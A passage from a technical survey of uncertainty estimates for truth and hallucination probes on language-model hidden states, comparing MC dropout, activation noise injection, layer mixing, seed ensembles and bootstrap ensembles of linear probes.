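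Their results for early layers matter more for probes. On a set of standard regression problems, the learned dropout rate for the input layer always fell to essentially zero. On handwritten digits, the rates for the first two layers also fell to essentially zero as the training set grew. A linear probe has only an input layer, so learning the rate could leave its dropout runs with no spread. Their networks had later layers that could represent the uncertainty instead, so the result may not transfer to probes, but the one-feature calculation also suggests that the spread could vanish.

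Tuning the dropout rate by the variational objective can also make predictions worse. In *Deep Insights*, Gal tried several dropout rates in a network with four hidden layers. When he assumed little noise in the data, rates with a better objective also gave better test likelihoods. When he assumed more noise, a rate of 0.5 had a better objective than no dropout but a worse test likelihood. One possible explanation he gives is that the dropout rate is part of the model, so changing it changes the posterior that q is supposed to approximate.

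### A fixed set of points

The dropout rate controls how often a weight is set to zero, but the weight can still take only two values, zero and its fitted value. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, point out that with P weights to drop there are 2^P masks, so q consists of 2^P separate points. These points are the fitted weight vector and every copy of it with some or all entries set to zero. With two weights, they are the corners of a rectangle that has one corner at the origin. The distribution therefore has several peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and the method determines their layout regardless of the data.

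Le Folgoc and colleagues illustrated this with a curve that was a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps. This model is linear in its weights, so they could compute the exact posterior. Dropout gave 1,024 candidate curves, none of which was the true one. The true model therefore had zero probability under q, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite. A Gaussian approximation that treated the weights as independent had a divergence of 3.2, and the most flexible one they tried had 0.84.

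The infinite figure is less serious than it sounds, because any finite list of weight vectors would also get it, including 50 draws from the exact posterior, which would be an excellent basis for predictions. The separate peaks also matter little for a linear probe that sums thousands of small contributions, because the sum is nearly Gaussian. A more serious problem is that the masks fix the points' positions, so the width of that Gaussian need not match the posterior's.

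In *Deep Insights*, Gal partly defends the points at zero. If each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a broad distribution under the prior (a "spike and slab" prior), then the best approximate posterior has a structure much like dropout's. Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest reading dropout as a change to the prior that favours zero weights. Under this reading, they add, standard MC dropout draws its masks from the prior and never updates them with the data.

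In the one-feature model, someone who starts with a 10% belief that the weight is exactly zero, and otherwise keeps the earlier prior, should lower that belief to about 0.4% after 10 examples. MC dropout at a rate of 0.1 still sets the weight to zero in 10% of passes, however many examples there are. The spike-and-slab prior makes dropout's structure reasonable, but to represent an updated belief, dropout would need a separate rate for each weight, learned from the data.

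### An infinite term in the bound

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) raise two mathematical problems with the derivation in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original argument.

One of them concerns variational Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by Gaussian noise and learns the amount of noise. Its prior density for a weight w is proportional to 1/|w|. This prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite and can't be scaled to 1. The posterior is generally improper too, although some improper priors lead to proper posteriors. Hron and colleagues show this with a logistic regression that has one weight and one training example (x = 1, y = 1), equivalent to a linear probe with a single coordinate. The likelihood is more than ½ for every positive weight, so the posterior mass above any positive weight k is at least half the prior mass there,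 which is infinite, and the mass near zero is also infinite.

Cutting the prior off at a very small and a very large weight does not fix this, because the posterior mean can still tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how the two limits move outwards. Hron and colleagues conclude that the method works as penalised fitting and that its uncertainty estimates do not have the usual Bayesian meaning. Ordinary dropout with a Gaussian prior does not have this problem.

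It does have the other one, which concerns the KL term in the lower bound from the previous section. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any finite set of points, while q puts all its probability on such a set. The KL term is then infinite or, strictly, undefined, and the bound gives no information. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian, but the divergence grows as the Gaussian narrows. Each tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3 per weight, or roughly 9,400 for a linear probe with 4,096 weights, and hardly changes any prediction.

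Hron and colleagues also offer a repair, which is to subtract the part of the blurred objective that grows without limit. They prove that what remains converges to a well-defined quantity, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Gal's alternative fix, which restricts the weights to a fine grid, leads to the same quantity. The subtracted part does not depend on the fitted weights, so subtracting it doesn't change the weights that dropout training finds.

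However, the repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-probability of the training labels. Hron and colleagues warn that using it to choose settings of the prior, such as its width, could favour settings that suit dropout's limited form over those that suit the data. They think this may explain why users usually have to choose these settings by checking performance on held-out data. That check takes little compute for a probe, and it is probably the safer way to choose the dropout rate too.

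### Missing uncertainty between clusters

An exact Bayesian version of a network trained on two well-separated clusters of data would usually be less certain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues ask whether any training procedure would let dropout represent this extra uncertainty.

Their main negative theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It assumes that dropout masks the hidden units but not the inputs. The output variance is then a sum over hidden units of a constant times the square of each unit's activation. An activation is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is convex (it never curves downwards), and so is the sum. On a line between two inputs, a convex variance can't be higher than the larger of its values at the two ends, so if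 it is low at both clusters, it must also be low everywhere between them.

Foong and colleagues state the theorem for regression, but the proof uses only the form of the network and the mask, so the theorem also holds for the logit of an MLP probe. The theorem does not cover the spread of the probabilities, which the sigmoid distorts. Their other results depend on the number of layers and on where the mask acts.

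| Probe | Mask acts on | Variance of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | hidden state h | convex, as it also is under exact Bayesian linear regression |
| One hidden ReLU layer | hidden units only | convex |
| One hidden ReLU layer | h and hidden units | at h = 0, no higher than the highest value among any points that surround it |
| Two hidden ReLU layers | hidden units only | can come arbitrarily close to any continuous pattern, if the layers are wide enough |
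| Any depth | h and hidden units | some patterns impossible, such as low variance at two points with very different average logits |

For the linear probe in the first row, a convex variance is not a fault, because exact inference gives one too, as Foong and colleagues note. The objection applies mainly to MLP probes with one hidden layer. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had three, so the one-layer theorem does not cover dropout on its hidden units.

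Even if a network can represent the right uncertainty, training may not find it. Foong and colleagues trained regression networks of several depths on two clusters of points and compared them with a Gaussian process that gives the exact answer for infinitely wide networks. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Extra layers did not help. A related method, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, failed in the same way. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a better result for this related method, though it is not evidence about dropout. With three hidden layers, the network's uncertainty was clearly higher in the gap, but still lower than that of a more accurate sampling method.

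Foong and colleagues also tested the practical effect on a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. They started each model with five labelled points, then 50 times added a label for the point with the highest variance. With one hidden layer, dropout had a test error of 0.69 under this strategy, compared with 0.22 with randomly chosen points. For the Gaussian process, choosing by variance instead of at random cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04. With dropout, the strategy kept selecting points from clusters it had already sampled heavily because the uncertainty there did not fall, which is the problem Osband had raised. With three hidden layers, choosing by variance helped dropout, but only by about 10%.

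Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen such methods fail on it, so the result shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, cites two studies of image classifiers in which labelling the images whose dropout predictions were most uncertain improved the networks significantly. Foong and colleagues also say that gaps between clusters matter most when there are few input dimensions. Hidden states have thousands, and nobody seems to have checked whether the statements a probe gets wrong tend to lie between clusters of its training data.

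### The spread depends on the axes

For linear probes, two other problems follow from the variance formula in the previous section, [p / (1 − p)] Σ (w_i h_i)². First, the variance depends on the choice of coordinates. If a user rotates the axes of the hidden state and rotates the weights to match, no logit changes, but the order in which dropout ranks inputs by uncertainty can reverse.

For example, a probe with weights (1, 1), a constant of zero and a dropout rate of 0.5 has p / (1 − p) = 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees points one of them along the weights.

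| Input | Hidden state | Logit | Dropout variance, original axes | Dropout variance, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| B | (3, −1.5) | 1.5 | 11.25 | 2.25 |

B looks far more uncertain than A on the original axes, but the rotation reverses their order. After the rotation, the whole logit comes from one coordinate, so the variance is the logit squared. Every linear probe has such a rotation, and on those axes the spread of the logit gives no information beyond the deterministic pass. The spread is also largest for the most extreme logits, which are normally the most confident verdicts.

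An exact posterior gives the same answer on both sets of axes if the prior depends only on the length of the weight vector, as the usual Gaussian prior does. This is because the posterior includes how the uncertainties of different weights are related. For example, if two coordinates always rise and fall together in the training data, the data determine the sum of their weights much better than the difference. The formulas in *Deep Insights* show that dropout instead treats each weight's noise as independent on whatever axes it is given.

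Some of a language model's own coordinates may not be arbitrary, and dropping one of those may remove something real. But users often change the axes for convenience or accuracy before training a probe, as *Grounding Probes* does, and it would be a coincidence if the new axes also gave the right uncertainty. Retraining with dropout on the new axes also changes the weights, so the deterministic verdicts may shift a little.

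### New features with almost no weight

The variance formula also multiplies each coordinate by its weight, so changing a coordinate whose weight is near zero has little effect on the variance. Suppose one coordinate was zero throughout training. The labels give no information about its weight, and weight decay keeps that weight near zero, say at 0.01. If the probe is then applied to a new kind of statement for which the coordinate is 5, the coordinate adds about 0.0003 to the variance of the logit at a dropout rate of 0.1.

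An exact posterior would give a much less certain prediction for this input. The training data contain no information about the weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. With a prior variance of 1, the coordinate adds 25 to the variance of the logit, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 and is enough to turn a confident prediction into a guess. Dropout adds almost no variance for this coordinate because its weight is near zero, even though the training data gave no evidence that the coordinate doesn't matter.

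Gal, Hron and Kendall describe the underlying cause in *Concrete Dropout*. At a fixed dropout rate, a model can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it reaches zero uncertainty when every weight is zero. They call this a degeneracy and propose learning the rate to fix it. But a different rate would hardly help with an ignored coordinate. Even at a rate of 0.5, the coordinate in the example would add only 0.0025.

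This is common with probes. With 600 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, the training states vary in at most 600 independent directions, which leaves about 3,500 in which they don't vary. Most of these directions mix many coordinates, so a shift along one changes some coordinates with nonzero weight, but the effect on the spread is tiny. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 5 in a direction absent from training adds about 0.0007 to the variance across runs at a dropout rate of 0.1.

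The exact posterior's figure of 25 is not necessarily more useful. It comes entirely from the prior, and a narrower prior would give a smaller figure. The new coordinate might also reflect something irrelevant to the statement's truth, such as a change of writing style, in which case the exact posterior would overstate the uncertainty and dropout would not. But if the coordinate does bear on whether the statement is true, the spread of dropout runs would show almost none of the added uncertainty.

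### Ranking errors without a posterior

These objections undermine the claim that dropout's spread measures what a probe doesn't know, but the spread could still help find errors. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, study systems that reject a network's doubtful predictions, and they require only that an uncertainty score rise with the chance of an error. A score can do that without coming from a posterior. Foong and colleagues leave open how much the practical successes of such methods depend on resembling exact inference.

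A spread that is too wide or too narrow by the same factor everywhere would still rank errors correctly. Faults that change the ranking are more worrying. A rarely seen feature can look safe, the spread depends on the choice of axes, and an unfamiliar coordinate with almost no weight adds little to the spread. To find out how often these faults matter for a given probe, a user can test on labelled statements kept out of training whether the spread identifies wrong verdicts better than the deterministic probability's distance from 0.5 does. Some of those statements should be of kinds that the probe did not see in training, since a test on familiar kinds would miss the fault with unfamiliar coordinates.

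## What changes when the noise is put into the language model instead of the probe?

The dropout runs described so far all start from the same hidden state h, because the language model runs only once. The masks vary the probe's weights, so the spread shows how much the probe's output depends on them. Researchers can instead keep the probe fixed and add noise to the language model while it computes h. Each run then produces a slightly different hidden state, and the spread of the probe's logits shows how stable the language model's computation is. Most studies of this approach measure how much the language model's written answers vary, rather than a probe's logits.

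### Fixed weights, moving hidden states

The toy probe from the first section has weights (1.5, −0.5, −1.0) and a constant of −0.3. Suppose two noisy passes of the language model shift its hidden state as follows:

| Pass | Hidden state | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Noisy pass A | (1.0, −0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Noisy pass B | (0.5, −1.0, 0.9) | 0.05 | 0.51 |

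The hidden state moves about equally far in both noisy passes. A linear probe's logit changes only when the hidden state moves along the probe's weight vector. In pass A it moves at right angles to that vector, so the logit stays the same.

It also matters where the noise enters. If a user adds independent noise with variance s² to every coordinate of h itself, the variance of the logit is s² Σ w_i². This formula doesn't contain h, so every input gets the same spread and the spread is useless as a warning. The noise has to enter at an earlier layer, so that the model processes it before the probe reads the result. For small noise, the variance of the logit is then roughly

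s² Σ g_j²

where g_j is the rate at which the logit changes with the j-th disturbed activation. These rates differ from input to input, so the spread measures how sensitive the probe's verdict is to small changes inside the model.

Noise added above the probe's layer does not change the probe's output on a text that is already written. A language model computes layer 16 from the layers below it, so noise in layers 20 to 32 can affect a probe at layer 16 only by changing the words the model writes.

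Every sample now needs another pass of the language model, which takes far more compute than rerunning the probe. For a fixed text, a user can store the output of the lower layers, which have no noise, and rerun only the rest. If the noise is applied from layer 20 of 32 upwards, each extra sample still takes about two fifths of the compute of a full pass.

### Models trained without dropout

The obvious way to add noise to a language model is to switch on dropout inside it, but many developers no longer train with dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) describe how dropout rates fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the text models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and then to no reported dropout in LLaMA. Dropout guards against overfitting, and a model that sees each piece of text only once has little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues trained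 BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and reading. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the results worse.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) adds that many popular models, including the LLaMA family, have no dropout layers. Training without dropout seems common, but neither paper establishes how common, because neither counts models or covers those released in 2026.

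If a language model was trained without dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's variational argument does not apply, because it assumes training with dropout. Dropout masks applied at test time then sample from a distribution that was never fitted to the data.

Dropout can also make the model's answers less accurate. Liu and colleagues dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper layers' MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Doing this at test time reduced accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%. When they added a small amount of noise to the outputs instead, accuracy was 70.8%. They suggest that dropout removes information the model needs, while additive noise only perturbs it. However, they did not match the size of the two disturbances, so the difference in accuracy may be due to the amount of noise as well as its type.

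MC dropout also performed poorly in an earlier test on language models. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline for their own method, which scores an answer by how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. They tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For MC dropout, they ran five passes and used the variance of the output probabilities to predict which answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven models.

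| Domain | MC dropout, five passes | Entropy, one ordinary pass | Chain-of-embedding (CoE-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.523 | 0.661 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.501 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.639 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.537 | 0.590 | 0.650 |

MC dropout was barely better than chance, and a single ordinary pass beat it in every domain. But the test may have been unfair. Wang and colleagues don't give a dropout rate in their description of the baseline, and a standard deviation estimated from five passes is typically off by about 35%. They also averaged the top token's probability over the whole answer before comparing passes, which could hide instability in a few words.

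### Adding noise to the activations

Liu and colleagues replace dropout with additive noise, which works on any model whose activations a user can change:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers, each uniform between 0 and a maximum α.
2. Generate a complete answer while adding this vector to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token. Choose the words with some randomness too, at a "temperature" of 0.5.
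3. Repeat with a new vector until there are ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the ten final answers.

If seven answers are "3" and three are "4", the entropy is 0.88 bits. The table shows how well high entropy identifies questions whose most frequent answer is wrong, measured by AUROC without and with noise, on school mathematics (GSM8K), commonsense questions (CSQA) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
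|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain is 0.046 on mathematics, 0.020 on commonsense questions and 0.011 on trivia. Liu and colleagues think the gain is larger when the model reasons in several steps because uncertainty accumulates.

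Raising the temperature also adds randomness, so it can test whether more randomness of any kind would have the same effect as the noise. Without noise, the AUROC on GSM8K stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, while adding noise at 0.8 increased it further. The noise therefore seems to add something that random word choice does not. On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. Noise raised the AUROC of answer entropy from about 0.74 to 0.75, while a score based on the model's word probabilities reached 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it.

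Liu and colleagues interpret the noise as sampling from an approximate posterior. They reason that a model trained on so much text should have a narrow posterior, so a narrow distribution around the trained weights is a reasonable substitute. The noise level α is better understood as a setting of the detector, because they chose it by how well it detected errors on validation questions, and the best value changed with the questions. For Mistral-7B it was 0.03 on mathematics, 0.07 on commonsense questions and 0.01 on trivia. A model's posterior depends on its training data, so it can't be seven times wider for one set of test questions than for another. For Llama-3.2-3B, tuning α once instead of separately for each dataset cut the gain on mathematics from 0.062 to 0.034.

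Adding the same noise vector at every disturbed layer has a similar problem. They do this because the layers' contributions add up and independent noise would partly cancel. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise. But if the later layers pass the noise on unchanged, shared noise over nine layers adds up to a standard deviation about three times that of independent noise of the same strength. Shared noise may simply have worked better because it disturbed the model more.

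None of these scores comes from a trained probe. The closest is EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states vary across the answers. Noise raised its AUROC on TriviaQA only from 0.777 to 0.782. According to Wang and colleagues, EigenScore is computed from the middle layer, which noise in the top third of the layers can affect only by changing the generated words. A probe on a middle layer would need noise in the layers below it. Liu and colleagues' comparison of layers on CSQA suggests that this could work. The AUROC was 0.676 without noise, 0.691 with noise in the upper layers and 0.700 with noise in the lower layers.

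### Mixing layers in a single pass

*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to avoid repeated passes through the language model. Neighbouring upper layers often hold similar hidden states, and the paper's sampling method, MC-FLUE, blends a run of such layers at random. For each coordinate, it draws weights that sum to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution and uses them to average that coordinate's values across the layers. Each new draw of weights gives a new sample, so one pass can supply any number of samples.

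However, no noise enters the model's computation, so the samples can vary only as much as the layers already differ. With K layers and a concentration c, which sets how close to equal the random weights are, the variance of a blended coordinate is

(variance of its values across the K layers) / (Kc + 1)

If three layers hold the values 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, their variance is 0.027. With c = 1, the blended value has a variance of 0.0067 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The user's choice of c sets the overall size of the spread, as the choice of dropout rate does.

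Gao and colleagues argue that MC-FLUE imitates MC dropout. They claim that the two output distributions converge as the layers become perfectly similar and c grows without limit. The claimed agreement therefore holds only in a limit where, by the formula above, the variance of MC-FLUE's samples falls to zero. Their argument then compares the averages of the two sets of samples, which can agree even if the spreads differ. Their experiments are also far from this limit, because they accept layers with a cosine similarity as low as 0.75 (an angle of 41 degrees). The main experiments do not include MC dropout, so they do not show how closely MC-FLUE imitates it in practice.

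MC-FLUE may still be useful as an error detector. Averaged over eight models, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.81 on trivia, search-engine questions and reading comprehension, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Semantic entropy did better on arithmetic and biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.87 on both, while MC-FLUE had 0.77 and 0.81. In a timing test, MC-FLUE took 15 minutes and semantic entropy took 76. But on LLaMA 3.1 8B, the newest of the eight models, MC-FLUE was worse on all five datasets, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.76 on reading comprehension. Gao and colleagues also use a second learned model to combine the scores for individual tokens into one score per answer, so the results do not isolate the effect of the blending.

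### Making a model unsure on purpose

Dropout inside the language model can also help train the probe. A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct needs examples of wrong answers, and strong models get most questions right. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) therefore deliberately degraded the model by running it on 1,000 easy questions with dropout in its attention blocks. They trained a linear probe on the resulting hidden states to predict which answers were right. They then applied the probe to the original model without dropout, which takes only one pass per question.

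Hager and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of hard questions, GPQA and the science part of MMLU-Pro. The probe read the hidden state either before or after the model wrote its answer. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, dropout in the language model gave a lower Brier score than training the probe on the undisturbed model. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, where the model answered only 25% of the questions correctly, dropout cut the after-answer probe's Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227 and its ECE from 0.551 to 0.179.

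However, the probes did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose in six comparisons and fell in six. A probe that always returns 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and the dropout-trained probes beat that in only four of the 12 comparisons. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering probabilities that were far too high. On easy science questions, where the models were right at least about 93% of the time, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six comparisons.

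Hager and colleagues also trained the probes on ambiguous questions to see whether uncertainty in the question could replace uncertainty in the model. This was less reliable than dropout. It lowered the Brier score in eight of 12 comparisons, but AUROC fell in seven, once from 0.685 to 0.435.

The table compares dropout in the attention blocks of Llama-3.1-8B with dropout in its MLP blocks. Each cell gives the Brier score and then the AUROC.

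| Questions and time of reading | No dropout | Attention dropout | MLP dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before the answer | 0.719, 0.550 | 0.267, 0.592 | 0.550, 0.449 |
| GPQA, after the answer | 0.494, 0.685 | 0.227, 0.624 | 0.242, 0.590 |
| MMLU-Pro, before the answer | 0.552, 0.558 | 0.252, 0.563 | 0.397, 0.486 |
| MMLU-Pro, after the answer | 0.423, 0.741 | 0.219, 0.708 | 0.233, 0.657 |

Attention dropout did better than MLP dropout on both measures in every row, by a wide margin before the answer and a small one after it. Hager and colleagues suggest that noise that enters earlier and then passes through the model's normal processing produces hidden states more like those of real uncertainty. This is plausible, but the comparison covers one model, and the same dropout rate may disturb the two kinds of block by different amounts. Location mattered much less for additive noise in Liu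 and colleagues' test on CSQA, where the AUROC was 0.691 with noise in the attention blocks and 0.700 with noise in the MLP blocks.

### Stable and wrong

If a probe's logit swings widely across noisy passes, small disturbances to the model's computation can overturn the probe's verdict, so a user has reason to check it. A steady logit is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because a model can be consistently wrong. Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to some of Xi and colleagues' multiple-choice questions even when the options were reshuffled. They did not add noise to the activations, but an error that survives reshuffling may well survive small noise too. Ten noisy passes would then produce similar hidden states, and the probe would return nearly the same mistaken score each time.

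Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this limit. Their best AUROC was 0.827, so a randomly chosen wrong answer still had lower entropy than a randomly chosen right one about one time in six, counting ties as half.

Steady logits also say nothing about whether the probe's weights are any good. A probe trained on 20 statements will return nearly the same logit for nearly the same hidden state, however poor its weights are. A user who has already paid for several noisy hidden states can test the weights as well by drawing a fresh dropout mask in the probe for each one, at almost no extra cost. For a linear probe with independent noise in the two places, the variance of the logit is

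w̄ᵀSw̄ + h̄ᵀVh̄ + tr(VS)

where w̄ and h̄ are the average weights and hidden state, and V and S are their covariance matrices. The first term comes from the language model, the second from the probe, and the third from the two varying together in the same pass. If the model is stably wrong, the first and third terms are close to zero. The second can still be large, but it reflects doubt about the probe's weights and need not rise when the model is mistaken. To catch such errors, the probe needs labelled examples of them in its training data, and their hidden states must differ in some way from those of correct answers.

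## Does disagreement among separately trained probes signal error?

The dropout runs in the earlier sections all use a single trained probe. Another option is to train several probes and compare their outputs on the same input. When two probes disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, but they can also agree because both make the same mistake. How often that happens depends on what makes the probes differ, and the standard way of making neural networks differ has almost no effect on linear probes.

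### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several copies of a network on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. They averaged the copies' probabilities and suggested using five by default. Their experiments, like most later work on deep ensembles, concern whole networks rather than probes.

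Monte Carlo dropout is also a kind of ensemble, whose members share their weights. Sharing seems to limit how much the members can differ. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared dropout samples with independently trained networks on classifying small photographs. The weight vectors of the independently trained networks were almost at right angles, and the networks often gave different labels to the same image. Dropout samples from one trained network stayed close to that network's own predictions. At the same accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed more than dropout samples did.

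Fort and colleagues explain this by the shape of the training loss. A deep network's loss has many separate low regions, which correspond to different ways of classifying the images. Networks trained from different random starts reach different regions, while dropout samples stay around one. The difference was large on unfamiliar inputs. On photographs of house numbers, the predictions of independent networks had an average divergence of 0.384. Four other ways of sampling around a single training run gave between 0.034 and 0.155, but the paper lists no figure for dropout.

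### A linear probe has only one optimum

The loss of a linear probe has no separate low regions. With L2 regularisation, training minimises

loss(w) = Σ (log loss on example n) + (λ/2) |w|²

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Along any direction u of length 1, the curvature of this loss is

Σ P_n(1 − P_n)(u·h_n)² + λ

where P_n is the probe's probability for example n and h_n is its hidden state. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the curvature is at least λ everywhere. A surface that always curves upwards has one lowest point, and a solver that runs for long enough reaches it from any start. Five random seeds therefore return the same probe five times, apart from rounding. Their unanimous verdict shows only that the solver worked.

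Probes trained by gradient descent without a penalty are a partial exception. Each update to the weights is a weighted sum of training hidden states, so it cannot change the weights in directions at right angles to all of those states, and the random starting weights remain in those directions. The effect is usually tiny. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, shifting a hidden state by 5 in one of these directions adds 0.0025 to the variance of its logit across seeds. This number also depends on the user's choice of starting scale, which acts much like a prior.

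Even when a loss allows several solutions, training from different random starts may not find them. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method for training truth probes without labels, has a non-convex loss. Yet the forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that ten CCS runs with different seeds found roughly the same direction on each dataset. Many other directions also worked well, since the first 20 probes had similar accuracies on most datasets even when each was forced to be at right angles to all earlier ones. On the question-answering model UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%.

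In a reply to the post, a developer of CCS asked whether these probes sort statements into true and false the same way. If they do, they would rarely disagree despite having very different weights. Their similar accuracy does not answer this, because two probes with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

### Other ways to make probes differ

Users can vary several other things between members. Each source of variation exposes a different weakness.

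| What differs between members | What disagreement may reveal | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled training data | Too few relevant examples | Labelling rules and hidden states |
| Separate training sets | A pattern that holds for only some topics or labellers | Hidden states |
| Layer | Information that is clear at one depth and not at another | The language model and the labels |
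| Attention head | Information that only some heads carry | The language model and the labels |
| Token position | Dependence on where the probe reads the text | The language model and the labels |
| Random start (MLP or attention probes) | Several solutions that fit the same examples | Training data and hidden states |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state before it classifies the text. Its loss, like an MLP probe's, can have several low regions, so training with different random seeds can produce different probes.

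In the forum post, adding "That's right!" after an answer made CCS probes on the last layer of the language model GPT-J much less accurate, while probes eight layers earlier were less affected. A user who compares probes on both layers might therefore see them disagree when irrelevant text at the end of the input causes one of them to make an error.

In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. To detect hallucinations, they trained a separate logistic regression on each layer's hidden state and each attention head's output. They kept up to ten of these detectors and fed their probabilities into a final logistic regression, which usually beat earlier hallucination detectors. But they measured the AUROC of the combined score, which does not show whether inputs on which the detectors disagree are more likely to be misjudged.

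### A bootstrap ensemble of linear probes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling the training data made their deep networks worse, because each network saw fewer distinct examples. But they recommend it for models whose training has a single optimum, and a regularised linear probe is such a model. The procedure, called the bootstrap, is as follows:

1. Run the language model once on all N training statements and store the hidden states and labels.
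2. Draw N statements at random with replacement. Some appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Fit a linear probe to this sample, with the same penalty λ as the main probe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M probes.
5. For a new input, compute one hidden state, apply all M probes to it, and record the mean and spread of their logits.

If several training statements concern the same fact, drawing these near-copies separately makes the training set look larger than it is, and the spread among the probes comes out too small. Drawing them as a group avoids this. To avoid losing accuracy, the user can take the prediction from a probe trained on all the data and use the other probes only to measure the spread.

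The bootstrap simulates collecting a new training set of the same size and refitting the probe. The spread of the refitted weights therefore estimates their sampling error, the part of the probe's uncertainty that comes from which training examples were drawn.

Dropout's spread did not measure this in the earlier one-feature model, where y = wx + noise. With n examples, the average bootstrap variance of the fitted weight is (n − 1)/(n + 1)².

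| Examples (n) | Exact posterior variance | Dropout, p = 0.1 | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.088 | 0.0097 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.090 | 0.0010 |

The bootstrap variance shrinks as data accumulate and stays close to the exact value. It also ranks the uncertainty of two weights correctly in the case where dropout failed, in which one feature is active in 1,000 examples and the other in 10. The bootstrap variance of the rarer feature's weight is about 80 times that of the other's, close to the exact ratio of 91. Rotating the axes of the hidden state does not change the bootstrap spread, because the L2 penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, so each refitted probe rotates with the axes.

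### What the bootstrap misses

The penalty can make all the probes agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a user fits the one-feature model to 10 examples with a penalty 100 times stronger. The fitted weight averages 0.09 although the true weight is 1, and the bootstrap standard deviation is only about 0.03. The probes agree closely because the penalty pulls all their weights towards zero. An exact posterior based on the same narrow prior would also be overconfident, but less so, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Probes with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples often need a strong penalty, so this kind of misleading agreement may be common.

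Unfamiliar directions are an even bigger gap. At the optimum, the weight vector of a regularised probe is

w = (1/λ) Σ (y_n − P_n) h_n

where y_n is the label, 1 or 0. The vector is a sum of training hidden states, so every member has a weight of exactly zero in any direction at right angles to all of them. If a new kind of statement moves the hidden state in such a direction, no member's logit changes and the spread stays the same. The bootstrap therefore shares dropout's blindness to new features, which an exact posterior would treat as uncertain.

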